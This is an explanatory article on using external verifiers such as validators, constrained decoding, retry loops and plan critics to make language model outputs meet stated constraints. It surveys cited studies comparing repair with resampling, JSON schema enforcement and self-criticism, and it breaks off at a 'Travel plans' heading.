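# Feedback from external verifiers for enforcing constraints on language model outputs

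## Open loops, closed loops and external verifiers

Feedback from external verifiers is a method for making a language model's output meet a stated requirement. A program, solver, simulator or separate model tests the output. Depending on the result, the surrounding software releases the text, discards it, or sends it back to the model with a description of the fault. Engineers use this method when an almost correct output has little value, such as a program that fails to compile because of one error or a travel plan with one impossible connection.

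A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) explains that at each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because the choice is usually random, the same prompt can produce different texts.

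An instruction such as "use at most 50 words" enters this process as more tokens. It makes shorter texts more likely, but no step measures the finished text. Some models reason before they answer and may count the words of a draft, but the count is itself generated text and can be wrong. In control engineering, an open-loop system acts on an instruction without measuring the result, and Nosrati and colleagues classify prompting as open-loop control. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with an ordinary software component. A programmer can declare that a function returns a whole number, and a compiler will reject code that breaks the declaration. No equivalent check enforces a word limit in a prompt.

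### Closing the loop

A heater on a timer is an open-loop system because it runs for an hour every morning regardless of the room's temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature, comparing it with the setting, switching the heater on or off, and measuring again.

The same parts appear in software that writes product descriptions for a shop. Suppose each description must contain the part number, say TX-4410, and have at most 50 words.

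| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Product description |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 °C | At most 50 words, with TX-4410 in the text |
| Measured output | 17 °C | 63 words, part number present |
| Error | 3 °C too cold | 13 words too many |
| Controller | The switch that turns the heater on | The code that decides to release, retry or ask for a revision |
| Thing controlled (the "plant") | The heated room | The language model and the text it produces |

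The first draft has 63 words, so the code prompts the model to cut at least 13. The second draft has 48 words but omits the part number, so the code reports the omission. The third draft has 49 words and includes the part number, so the code releases it.

The analogy is weak at the second draft. Heat reliably warms a room, but a model asked to shorten a text may leave it just as long, or fix the length and damage something else. Physical loops can fail too, since one that corrects every error in theory can still oscillate or diverge in practice, according to IEEE's reference page *Feedback control*.

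Researchers who borrow this vocabulary assign the parts differently. Nosrati and colleagues treat the language model as the plant and the prompt as the input that steers it. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, call the model the controller because it decides how to change a draft in response to a report of the draft's faults. In Zhou and colleagues' system, ordinary code does all the measuring and deciding, and the model only writes and edits. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, treat the same model as both controller and plant. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes an arrangement from industrial control in which the language model adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, which runs the machine.

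These labels affect where a reader looks for the fault when a loop fails. A model that receives a correct report but makes a useless edit is a poor controller in one paper and an unresponsive plant in another. Calling the model that writes or revises the text a "generator" avoids choosing between the two labels.

A closed loop does not have to include an external verifier. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a self-correcting model as a control loop with a sensor, an error signal and a controller. The sensor samples five solutions from the model and measures how well they agree. It also prompts the model to rate its confidence in each step and to judge whether each step follows from the one before. The loop measures its output, but nearly all of the measurement comes from the model that generated it. Zhou and colleagues object to such self-judgment because the model's judgments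 vary as much as its writing. The same text can pass on one run and fail on the next, and nobody can replay the decision afterwards.

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that gets feedback from a structural simulation and a check against the building code. The paper uses the term "open loop" for the same system without that feedback.

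### Constraints and verifier errors

A constraint is a requirement written as a yes-or-no test. "At most 50 words" is a constraint once the shop has fixed a rule for counting words, but "short and attractive" still needs a test. Jiang and colleagues write each constraint as a function c(y) that equals 1 if draft y passes and 0 if it fails. They multiply the results to get joint success, so a draft succeeds only if it passes every test. The 48-word draft without its part number scores 1 for length and 0 for content, which gives a joint success of 0.

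An external verifier is anything other than the generator itself that tests the generator's output. It also goes by other names. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) uses "validator" for external code that returns either a pass or a description of the failure, and planning researchers often say "critic".

A verifier is sound if it never passes an output that violates the constraint (a false acceptance), and complete if it never fails an output that satisfies it (a false rejection). If the shop's verifier looks only for the characters "TX-44", it is unsound, because it will accept a description of the wrong part, TX-4401. If it instead searches for the whole number but counts "stainless-steel" as two words where the shop's rule counts one, it is incomplete, because it will reject a description of exactly 50 words that contains the term. It will still reject every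 overlong text. Neither property is enough on its own, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Both properties are relative to the constraint as written. A sound verifier can accept a 45-word description that includes TX-4410 but gives the wrong voltage, because the constraint doesn't cover voltage.

Tests can easily accept wrong programs, since a few examples rarely cover everything a program should do. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, gave two small models 72 programming tasks. The loop used only simple public checks, and Rykhtik graded the answers afterwards with stricter hidden tests. The public checks had falsely accepted 25 candidates from one model and 11 from the other. For 16 of the 40 Python tasks, the prompt contained no runnable example, so the check could establish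 only that the code parsed, loaded and contained a function that could run. Rykhtik saw no false rejections, but *ORSMT* (2026), a study of software that checks optimization models, documents a verifier that rejected a certified answer of 34 because of an alternative whose listed costs add up to 37.

A false acceptance ends the loop, so the wrong output leaves the system and no later attempt can correct it. A false rejection uses up an attempt, and if the loop also returns a message, the generator tries to fix a fault that does not exist.

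### Gates, selectors and repair messages

A verifier can do three jobs, and claims that "verification helps" often leave unclear which one did the work.

As a gate, it answers yes or no and the system releases only what passes. After a rejection the system can send the original prompt again and hope for a better draw, which is resampling. The generator learns nothing about the failure. (Constrained decoding acts earlier, by blocking tokens that would break a formal rule while the model is still writing.)

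As a selector, the verifier ranks many candidates and the system keeps the best. Ranking needs a finer score than pass or fail. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes one way to get such a score from a separate model acting as judge. The method averages the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. The resulting score is continuous, which avoids the many ties that single grades would produce. Selection alone does not enforce a constraint. If five drafts have 53, 58, 60, 61 and 70 words, a selector can return the 53-word draft, which still exceeds the word limit.

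In repair, the verifier sends the generator a message about the rejected draft, and the generator revises the draft. The message can be just "rejected", or it can give the measurement ("63 words, limit 50") or list alternatives that would pass.

The same code can act as the gate and produce the diagnostic messages. Rykhtik separated these two functions by comparing two loops that used the same gate and started from the same first answers. After a rejection, one loop asked the model for a fresh answer to the original prompt, and the other showed it the rejected answer and the diagnostic. With one retry, the first model went from 37 correct answers to 43 with a fresh attempt and to 38 with repair. The second model went from 40 to 45 with a fresh attempt and to 46 with repair. The experiment shows that a gate and another try can account for much of a repair loop's apparent gain, but it does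 not show which method is better, because none of the differences Rykhtik tested was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Comparing repair with resampling at equal cost

If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, at least one of k attempts passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and four attempts, this is 76 percent. A repair loop that succeeds 70 percent of the time with four calls does worse than asking the same question four times and keeping an answer that passes, even though it does much better than a single call. A fair test therefore gives resampling the same verifier and the same budget as the loop, measured as the maximum number of attempts, calls or tokens.

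*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repairing programs gives a better chance of success than using the same amount of compute to draw more independent programs. The result depended on how the loop divided its compute between initial programs and repairs. With GPT-4 on a set of programming problems, ten initial programs with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 independent programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22 independent programs.

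*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows that the measured benefit of feedback depends heavily on the baseline. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6 percent of 378 short Python problems at the first attempt. With up to eight retries, each showing the model its failed program and the test output, it solved 68.8 percent, a gain of 12.2 points over a single attempt. But repeating the original prompt up to eight times solved 74.9 percent, with about half the output tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the two methods were nearly equal (81.0 percent with feedback, 82.0 without), so the result holds for weak generators on short programs and may well not carry over to strong ones.

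Compute can be measured in several ways when comparing repair with independent attempts. Allowing the same number of attempts still favors repair somewhat, because a repair prompt includes the failed draft and the verifier's message and so uses more input tokens. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of programs with machine-checked proofs, fixes the total number of generations, comparing N single attempts with N/15 chains of 15 rounds each.

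The sampling settings have to match as well. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that repair equaled or beat resampling for every model tested except one with 8 billion parameters, and used fewer tokens. But the repair runs always chose the most likely token, while the resampling runs sampled tokens at random. The comparison can help someone choose between those two setups, but it cannot isolate the effect of the error message.

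### What a sound gate guarantees

If a verifier is sound, every output it accepts satisfies the constraint, however poor the generator is. Planning researchers built a research program on this division of labor. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed that the language model generate candidate plans and external critics check them. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) used the same arrangement with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. The generator was better, but the kind of guarantee was the same because it comes entirely from the verifier.

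A sound gate does not guarantee an answer. It can reject every draft until the budget runs out, and for some requests no valid output exists. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) explains that soundness comes from the critics, while finding a solution depends on whether the generator ever proposes one. In its test on 180 travel-planning requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone solved 4.4 percent. With critics and up to ten rounds, it solved 25 percent, and the remaining requests ended without a plan.

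Stronger generators narrow that gap. Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models complete and correct reports on text constraints and allowed eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although verifier quality was the same for every model.

A designer therefore has to decide what the software does when the budget runs out. If it returns nothing or passes the request to a person, the guarantee still holds. Rykhtik's experiment kept the last candidate even when the checks had rejected it, which makes sense when every task has to be graded. A shop that did the same would publish the rejected 63-word description.

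## JSON output: blocking errors during generation or correcting them afterwards

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data. It stores values in named fields inside braces, as in {"part": "TX-4410", "qty": 3}. Developers often have a language model reply in JSON when another program will read the reply. The reply must parse, which means every brace, comma and quotation mark is in place. It must also match a schema, a specification that lists the required fields and the type and permitted values of each. The reply {"part": "TX-4410", "qty": "three"} parses, but it fails a schema that requires a whole number for "qty".

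Constrained decoding prevents such errors as the model writes. Validate-and-retry is a repair loop that corrects them in the finished reply.

### Masking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding begins by converting the schema into a grammar or an automaton, which keeps track of what may come next. After the characters "qty": the automaton is in a state that permits a digit and forbids a quotation mark. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), an early account of the method, does this with a parser that reads the unfinished text and returns the permitted next tokens. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that runs once per token:

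1. The software updates the automaton with the text so far.
2. It computes a mask, which marks each token in the vocabulary as permitted or blocked.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities.
4. The software sets the blocked tokens to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats, until it picks the end marker.

Suppose a model fills in a "color" field for a light blue cable, and the schema permits only "light gray" and "blue". The value could start with any of three tokens.

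| First token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| light | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67 |
| blue | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 |
| navy | 0.1 | 0 |

After "light", the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.9 and "gray" 0.1. The mask blocks "blue" here, so "gray" always follows. The masked model writes "light gray" 67 percent of the time, while the unmasked model would write it 6 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.1).

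With resampling, the only drafts that pass are "light gray", with probability 0.06, and "blue", with probability 0.30, so 83 percent of accepted drafts are "blue" (0.30 / 0.36). Statisticians call this conditioning on the whole output being valid. Masking gives a different result because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it.

Masking can greatly change how often a model produces each valid string. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a grammar permits 17 five-digit binary strings: 00000 and the 16 that begin with 1. A model that picks each digit by a fair coin toss, restricted to these strings, should produce each one 1/17 of the time, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

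Resampling avoids the distortion, but it needs 2.8 attempts on average in the color example and may run out of attempts. A correction method by Park and colleagues (2024) can take thousands of samples to start converging, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025). Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program to estimate how likely the model is to finish with valid text after each permitted token, and they use these estimates to adjust the token probabilities. This brought the distribution roughly four to five times closer to the correct one than masking did, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

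### Validating and retrying

Validate-and-retry needs no access to the model's probabilities. The prompt states the schema, and ordinary code parses the model's reply and checks each field. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, applied this method to medical records. The validator checks that each required field is present, has the right type, and satisfies any rule about permitted values, pattern or range. If it finds errors, the software sends the model the original case, the rejected reply, the errors and the schema. After three failed corrections, the software stops and records a failure.

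If the software always picks the most likely token (a setting called temperature zero), the same prompt produces the same reply, as *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) points out, so the prompt has to change between attempts. Returning the errors changes it. The section on text games and program repair discusses how much the wording of the errors helps.

Shen tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 320 invented cases each. Corrections raised the share of valid replies from 89.0 to 99.0 percent, with an average of 1.11 to 1.20 calls per case, but the third correction fixed no replies. Most errors were small. One model wrote "BD" for "twice daily" where the schema required "BID", and another put a prefix in front of a billing code. A typical remaining failure was a dose in mg/kg/hour. The schema may be at fault there, since none of its permitted units can express a rate.

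In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) ran a similar loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each run had three steps, each with a schema and up to three retries. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7 percent passed, and 948 of 973 runs eventually completed all three steps.

Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for most of the failures. It wrapped all 475 of its first replies in a code fence (marks that make text display as code), and the parser rejected every one. The error message covered only the parsing failure, but many of the replies also had a field that was too long. Haiku soon dropped the fence, but all 24 steps that used up their retries ended on a length error present since the first attempt. Verma recommends removing the fence before validation so that the first message includes the length error too, but did not test whether this would help.

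### What a schema can and cannot enforce

Both methods can enforce the form of a reply. Code that runs afterwards can also compare fields with each other or with outside data. For a record extracted from an invoice, the division looks like this:

| Requirement | Constrained decoding from a schema | Validation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The reply parses | Yes | Yes |
| It has a date in the form YYYY-MM-DD | Yes | Yes |
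| The line items add up to the total | No | Yes, with a few lines of code |
| The date is the one on the invoice | No | Only if the code can get the date from the invoice some other way |

Most of the remaining errors are in the last row. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of them produced valid output on 78.6 to 92.9 percent of tasks. With masking, all five did so on every task. Masking also corrected some content. For example, a model that had written a price as the text "4.98" had to write it as a number.

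The schema also allowed other content errors. On a task that called for a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

In some applications, schema errors are a minor part of the problem. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) checked circuit designs by GPT-4o-mini at four levels, starting with the schema. Only three designs, or 2.0 percent, failed the schema check, and constrained decoding alone does not guarantee that a design will pass any of the other three.

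A schema can require a false statement. Shen's schema requires "true" in the fields that record allergy checking and drug-interaction screening. A model that answers "false" gets an error message, and only "true" passes, even if nobody did the check. Masking with the same schema would force "true" on the first attempt.

### Coverage and cost

Masking guarantees a valid reply if the model finishes before its token limit and the masking software correctly implements the parts of the schema language that the schema uses. Geng and colleagues tested six masking tools on 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software. The table shows results for two groups of schemas. "Accepted" is the share of schemas that the tool processed without an error, and "valid" is the share for which it produced valid output.

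| Tool | Function calls: accepted / valid | Schemas with 100 to 500 fields: accepted / valid |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 100% / 90% | 100% / 13% |
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 60% / 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI's service | 89% / 89% | 9% / 9% |

OpenAI's row comes from a different model, so it is not directly comparable with the rest. The service rejected most of the large schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. Outlines failed on many schemas because it exceeded a 40-second time limit. XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 of the 45 categories of schema features in an official test suite.

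These figures date from January 2025, and the tools may have improved since. But *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the structured-output services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still supported only part of the schema language. On company filings with a 369-field schema, none of the output was valid, with or without the service. A system with large schemas therefore needs a validator even if it uses masking.

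Masking's effect on speed also depends on the tool. In Geng and colleagues' tests on function calls, the unmasked model took 15.4 milliseconds per token. Outlines took 30.3, plus 3.5 seconds to compile each schema. Guidance took 6.4, because it inserts text that the schema fully determines, such as field names, without running the model. Chavan measured a slowdown of less than 4 percent with XGrammar in 2026. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports that constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as plain prompting on school math problems.

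A retry loop adds work mainly when the model fails. It adds little at Shen's failure rates, but in Verma's test Haiku 4.5 needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, while a model that never failed would have needed three.

The two methods also work together. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, gave 21 models four small data-entry tasks, with and without a mode that guarantees parseable JSON but does not enforce a schema, and allowed up to three repairs in both cases. Averaged over the four tasks, first-attempt accuracy was 71 percent without the mode and 70 percent with it. After repairs, accuracy was 78 percent without the mode and 82 percent with it. The loop retried whenever a reply differed from the known correct answer. A real system would not have that answer, so these results probably overstate what it would gain from repair.

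### Whether the format makes answers worse

Tam, Wu and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. Will Kurt replied the same year that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the decline. Geng and colleagues then reran similar tasks with Kurt's prompts and found small gains from masking. On school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.1 percent without masking and between 81.6 and 83.8 percent with it, depending on the tool.

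Later experiments separate the effect of asking for JSON in the prompt from the effect of masking tokens, which the early debate often mixed. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on math, science and logic problems. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, compared with 1.6 for masking. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, and some improved.

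Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and argue that masking cannot hurt if the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same. Let P(Y*) be the probability that the unmasked model writes the correct answer Y*, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step on the way to that answer. Masking changes the probability of the correct answer to

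P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × …).

No Z exceeds 1, so the result is at least P(Y*) if the schema permits the correct answer. The proof is sound, but it compares masking only with a single unmasked attempt. In the color example, masking raises the probability of "blue" from 0.30 to 0.33, while resampling raises it to 0.83.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse of Lee and colleagues' result. Asking for JSON had effects on accuracy ranging from a 5.7-point gain to a 3.4-point loss. Masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Masking helped Llama models in Geng and colleagues' tests, so the effect can't be a fixed property of the model.

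Differences in scoring explain some of the disagreement. When a reply does not parse, Lee and colleagues still try to extract the answer, so fixing the format with masking adds little to the score. Nguyen and colleagues count such a reply as wrong. Their rule suits a system that passes replies straight to a program, while Lee and colleagues' rule is better for measuring reasoning.

The size of the schema matters too. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used a long prompt that asked the model to list the known values, describe its approach and verify each step, all inside JSON. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well as in free text (88.7 and 89.3 percent). Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent, largely because its replies hit the token limit. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high. Haiku lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' tests, so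 the large schema and tight token limit probably explain much of its decline here.

The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason in ordinary text and then produce the JSON. In Fan's experiment, this recovered about 80 percent of Haiku's loss and 87 percent of GPT-4o-mini's. Nguyen and colleagues describe a version that turns on the mask only when the reasoning ends, which added fewer than 15 tokens to a reply.

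### Critique and revision without a validator

*Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models* (Barbour and Zhan, 2026), a student workshop paper from the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested a loop in which a model reviews the format of its own output. It compared ordinary models with diffusion models, which fill in and refine many tokens in parallel, and with pairs combining one of each. The 50 prompts asked for scientific plans with fixed headings in a fixed order, two to four bullet points in most sections, no repetition and an end marker. Each single model wrote a draft, criticized it and revised it. Code scored the results, but the models got no feedback from the scoring, so they were correcting themselves.

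After revision, the share of outputs with all the headings rose from 66 to 76 percent for the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model but fell from 56 to 28 percent for the ordinary model of the same size. The ordinary model's share of outputs with correct bullet counts also fell, from 50 to 26 percent.

After revision, use of the end marker reached 100 percent for every model, but Barbour and Zhan's software added the marker to any revised text that lacked it. The score is therefore not evidence for their conclusion that revision greatly improves the models' use of the marker.

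The loop also revised every draft, even those that already met the requirements. Shen's loop instead returns a reply as soon as it passes, and none of the 854 replies that were valid on the first attempt became invalid.

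## Puzzles and plans: self-criticism compared with a sound verifier

In 2023, many researchers believed that a language model could improve its answers by criticizing them. They assumed that checking a solution is easier than finding one, as it is for many problems in computer science. RCI and Reflexion, two methods from that year, had a model review its answers and try again, and their developers reported large gains on math and general-knowledge questions.

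*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced those gains to the known correct answers, which both methods had used to decide when to stop. This kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the correct answers, allowing up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping at the known answer | Revised, model decides alone |
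|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, general-knowledge multiple choice | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, general-knowledge multiple choice | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

On the math problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse.

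Unequal comparisons had also made self-criticism look more effective than it was. In one popular method, several copies of a model debated the answer. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0 percent on school math, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2 percent. Another method asked for text containing specified words, but explained the task better in the revision prompt than in the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 percent, and revision lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

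*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024. It found no convincing case in which prompting alone made self-correction work on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks with unusually easy checks, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked when a reliable external source, such as a program that runs code, supplied the feedback, or when the model had been trained on large sets of corrections. The survey concluded that models could usually fix a fault once they had reliable feedback, but were poor at producing that feedback themselves. It also noted that few studies had compared self-correction with other methods that use a similar amount of computation.

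Both papers are now history, since they describe models from 2024 or earlier. The section on mathematical models of the loop covers newer measurements.

### Four tasks with exact verifiers

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compares self-criticism, external feedback and resampling in one experiment. It tests GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four tasks, where ordinary code can check the answers exactly.

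- **Game of 24.** The model combines four numbers, using each once, to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, evaluates the answer.
- **Graph coloring.** A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges). The model gives each vertex one of a few colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. A short program checks every edge.
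- **Blocksworld.** The model writes a plan for rearranging stacks of blocks, one block at a time. VAL, a standard plan validator, follows the plan step by step. It checks that each action is possible when its turn comes and that the last one reaches the goal.
- **Mystery Blocksworld.** This is the same puzzle with misleading names. "Pick up" becomes "attack", for example, and a block with nothing on top of it has the property "province" instead of "clear". VAL checks these plans too.

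All four tasks have many possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with n options, by contrast, a model can find the answer by elimination after n − 1 rejections, so even feedback that only marks an answer wrong is very informative. This probably contributed to GPT-3.5's rise to 89.7 percent in Huang and colleagues' test.

Each loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and every new prompt contained all the earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In the self-criticism loop, GPT-4 judged its own answer in a separate query, and the loop stopped when GPT-4 accepted it. In the other loops, the external verifier decided when to stop. Its feedback reported only that the answer was wrong, described the first error, or listed every error. Stechly and colleagues also tried resampling with the same verifiers.

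| Method | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-criticism | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound verifier, all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Resampling, 15 attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
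| Resampling, 25 attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

The last row shows that extra attempts helped little without a verifier. GPT-4 produced a correct coloring for at least 40 of the 100 graphs within 15 attempts, but the correct answer was seldom the most common one.

### Why self-criticism lost correct answers

Stechly and colleagues measured GPT-4's reliability as a verifier separately, on answers whose correctness they knew.

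| Task | False acceptance of wrong answers | False rejection of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph coloring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

When GPT-4 verified graph colorings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Its overall accuracy was still 72.4 percent because the other 382 of the 500 test colorings were wrong. A verifier that rejected every coloring would have scored 76.4 percent.

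These false rejections largely explain the fall from 16 to 2 percent. A single prompt produced about 16 correct colorings per 100 graphs. At a false rejection rate of 95.8 percent, GPT-4 would reject about 15 of them and keep revising. The loop returned the latest coloring when the rounds ran out, so the earlier correct one was lost.

False rejection can explain only part of the lower score, because the loop would still have scored about 16 percent if the last coloring had been as good as the first. The later colorings must have been worse, and misleading criticism is a likely cause. In one logged example, a coloring had three real conflicts, on the edges 9–11, 10–13 and 11–13. GPT-4 reported the first, missed the other two, and added a conflict between vertices 0 and 3, which have no edge between them. When Stechly and colleagues gave it 100 correct colorings to check, it reported conflicts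 on nonexistent edges in 72 of them.

Blocksworld was the only task in which self-criticism helped, and GPT-4's false rejection rate was lowest there. But GPT-4 still explained errors poorly. It rejected 25 of 40 of its own plans that contained an impossible step, but it never correctly identified both the step and the condition that failed.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging cut false rejections in the Game of 24 from 20.7 to 4.3 percent and raised the loop's success rate from 3 to 32 percent, close to the 38 percent achieved with SymPy's feedback. It also multiplied the verifier's output tokens by 17. In graph coloring, GPT-4 still rejected 60.2 percent of correct answers, and the loop solved no problems.

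Self-criticism does not always cause this collapse. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on Blocksworld from 49.8 to 89.3 percent by prompting it to check each action's preconditions and taking a vote among five such checks. Success with VAL was 91.5 percent.

### How much the content of the message matters

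Stechly and colleagues concluded that the gains came largely from enough guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback mattered much less than earlier research had suggested. Three of their four tasks fit this conclusion. In graph coloring, the four methods with a sound verifier and up to 15 attempts scored between 34 and 40 percent, and the one with the most detailed feedback scored lowest. With 100 problems per method and success rates near 40 percent, a gap of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance, so these results do not establish a ranking.

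Resampling also used fewer tokens per attempt because its prompt did not grow. Stechly and colleagues used resampling to reexamine Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a search program has the model propose and grade partial solutions. Tree of Thoughts had solved 74 percent of the same Game of 24 problems, and they estimated that it cost as much as about 150 ordinary attempts. With 150 ordinary attempts and SymPy as the verifier, GPT-4 solved 70 percent.

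Blocksworld is an exception to the paper's description of the differences between feedback levels as very small. A message describing the first error led to 87 percent success, compared with 60 percent for "wrong" alone and 68 percent for 15 independent attempts. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance. Even 25 independent attempts reached only 72 percent.

The content of the messages may explain this. In Blocksworld, a typical message is that step 7, picking up the red block, fails because the red block is not clear. The model can infer from this that it should first remove whatever is on top. In the Game of 24, the message gives the value of the failed expression, which helps little in finding a better one. In one log, GPT-4 tried expressions equal to 15, 18 and 17 before it found a solution for 1, 1, 4 and 6. In graph coloring, the message identifies two clashing vertices, but recoloring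 one may create a conflict with another neighbor.

Mystery Blocksworld has the same logical structure as Blocksworld, and VAL's messages contain the same kind of information for both. Yet in Mystery Blocksworld, describing the first error to the model led to 8 percent success, about the same as resampling. A precise message seems to help only if the model understands the task well enough to act on it, but Stechly and colleagues did not test this explanation.

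Resampling does little for the hardest graphs. If every graph were equally hard, 15 attempts with a 16 percent chance each would solve 93 percent of them. In fact they solved 40 percent, and ten more attempts added only 4 points. The 16 percent average evidently combines graphs that GPT-4 colors fairly often with many that it almost never does. In Blocksworld, the error message seems to have helped with the hard problems that resampling rarely solves.

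### The LLM-Modulo design

Many of the same researchers built these findings into a general design called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes and external critics check, as the first section described. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) specifies the parts in more detail.

The generator writes a candidate plan, and a bank of critics then checks it for different kinds of faults. Hard critics test correctness, such as whether each action is possible or whether the plan stays within budget. They can be validators such as VAL, simulators or unit tests. Soft critics judge style and preferences, and may themselves be language models. The loop can return a plan once all the hard critics accept it, so a mistaken soft critic cannot undermine the guarantee of correctness. Critics often need the plan in a particular format, and a language model can also translate it into that format.

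A controller collects the criticisms and assembles the next prompt. It can report only that the plan was rejected, or it can include one fault or all of them. Some critics can also suggest a partial plan that would work. The controller can summarize the criticisms or change the prompt to push the generator toward a different kind of solution. People help define the domain's rules and clarify each request, but they do not take part in the rounds of revision. This is meant to spare them that work and to prevent their hints from steering the model to the answer.

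With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 reached 82 percent in Blocksworld and 70 percent in Logistics, a task about delivering packages by truck and plane. In Mystery Blocksworld it reached about 10 percent.

A conventional planning program can solve such puzzles with far less computation, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge. They argue for using LLM-Modulo on problems that people state in ordinary language, with requirements that no planning program can fully represent. A critic needs to represent only the part of the problem that it checks.

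### Travel plans

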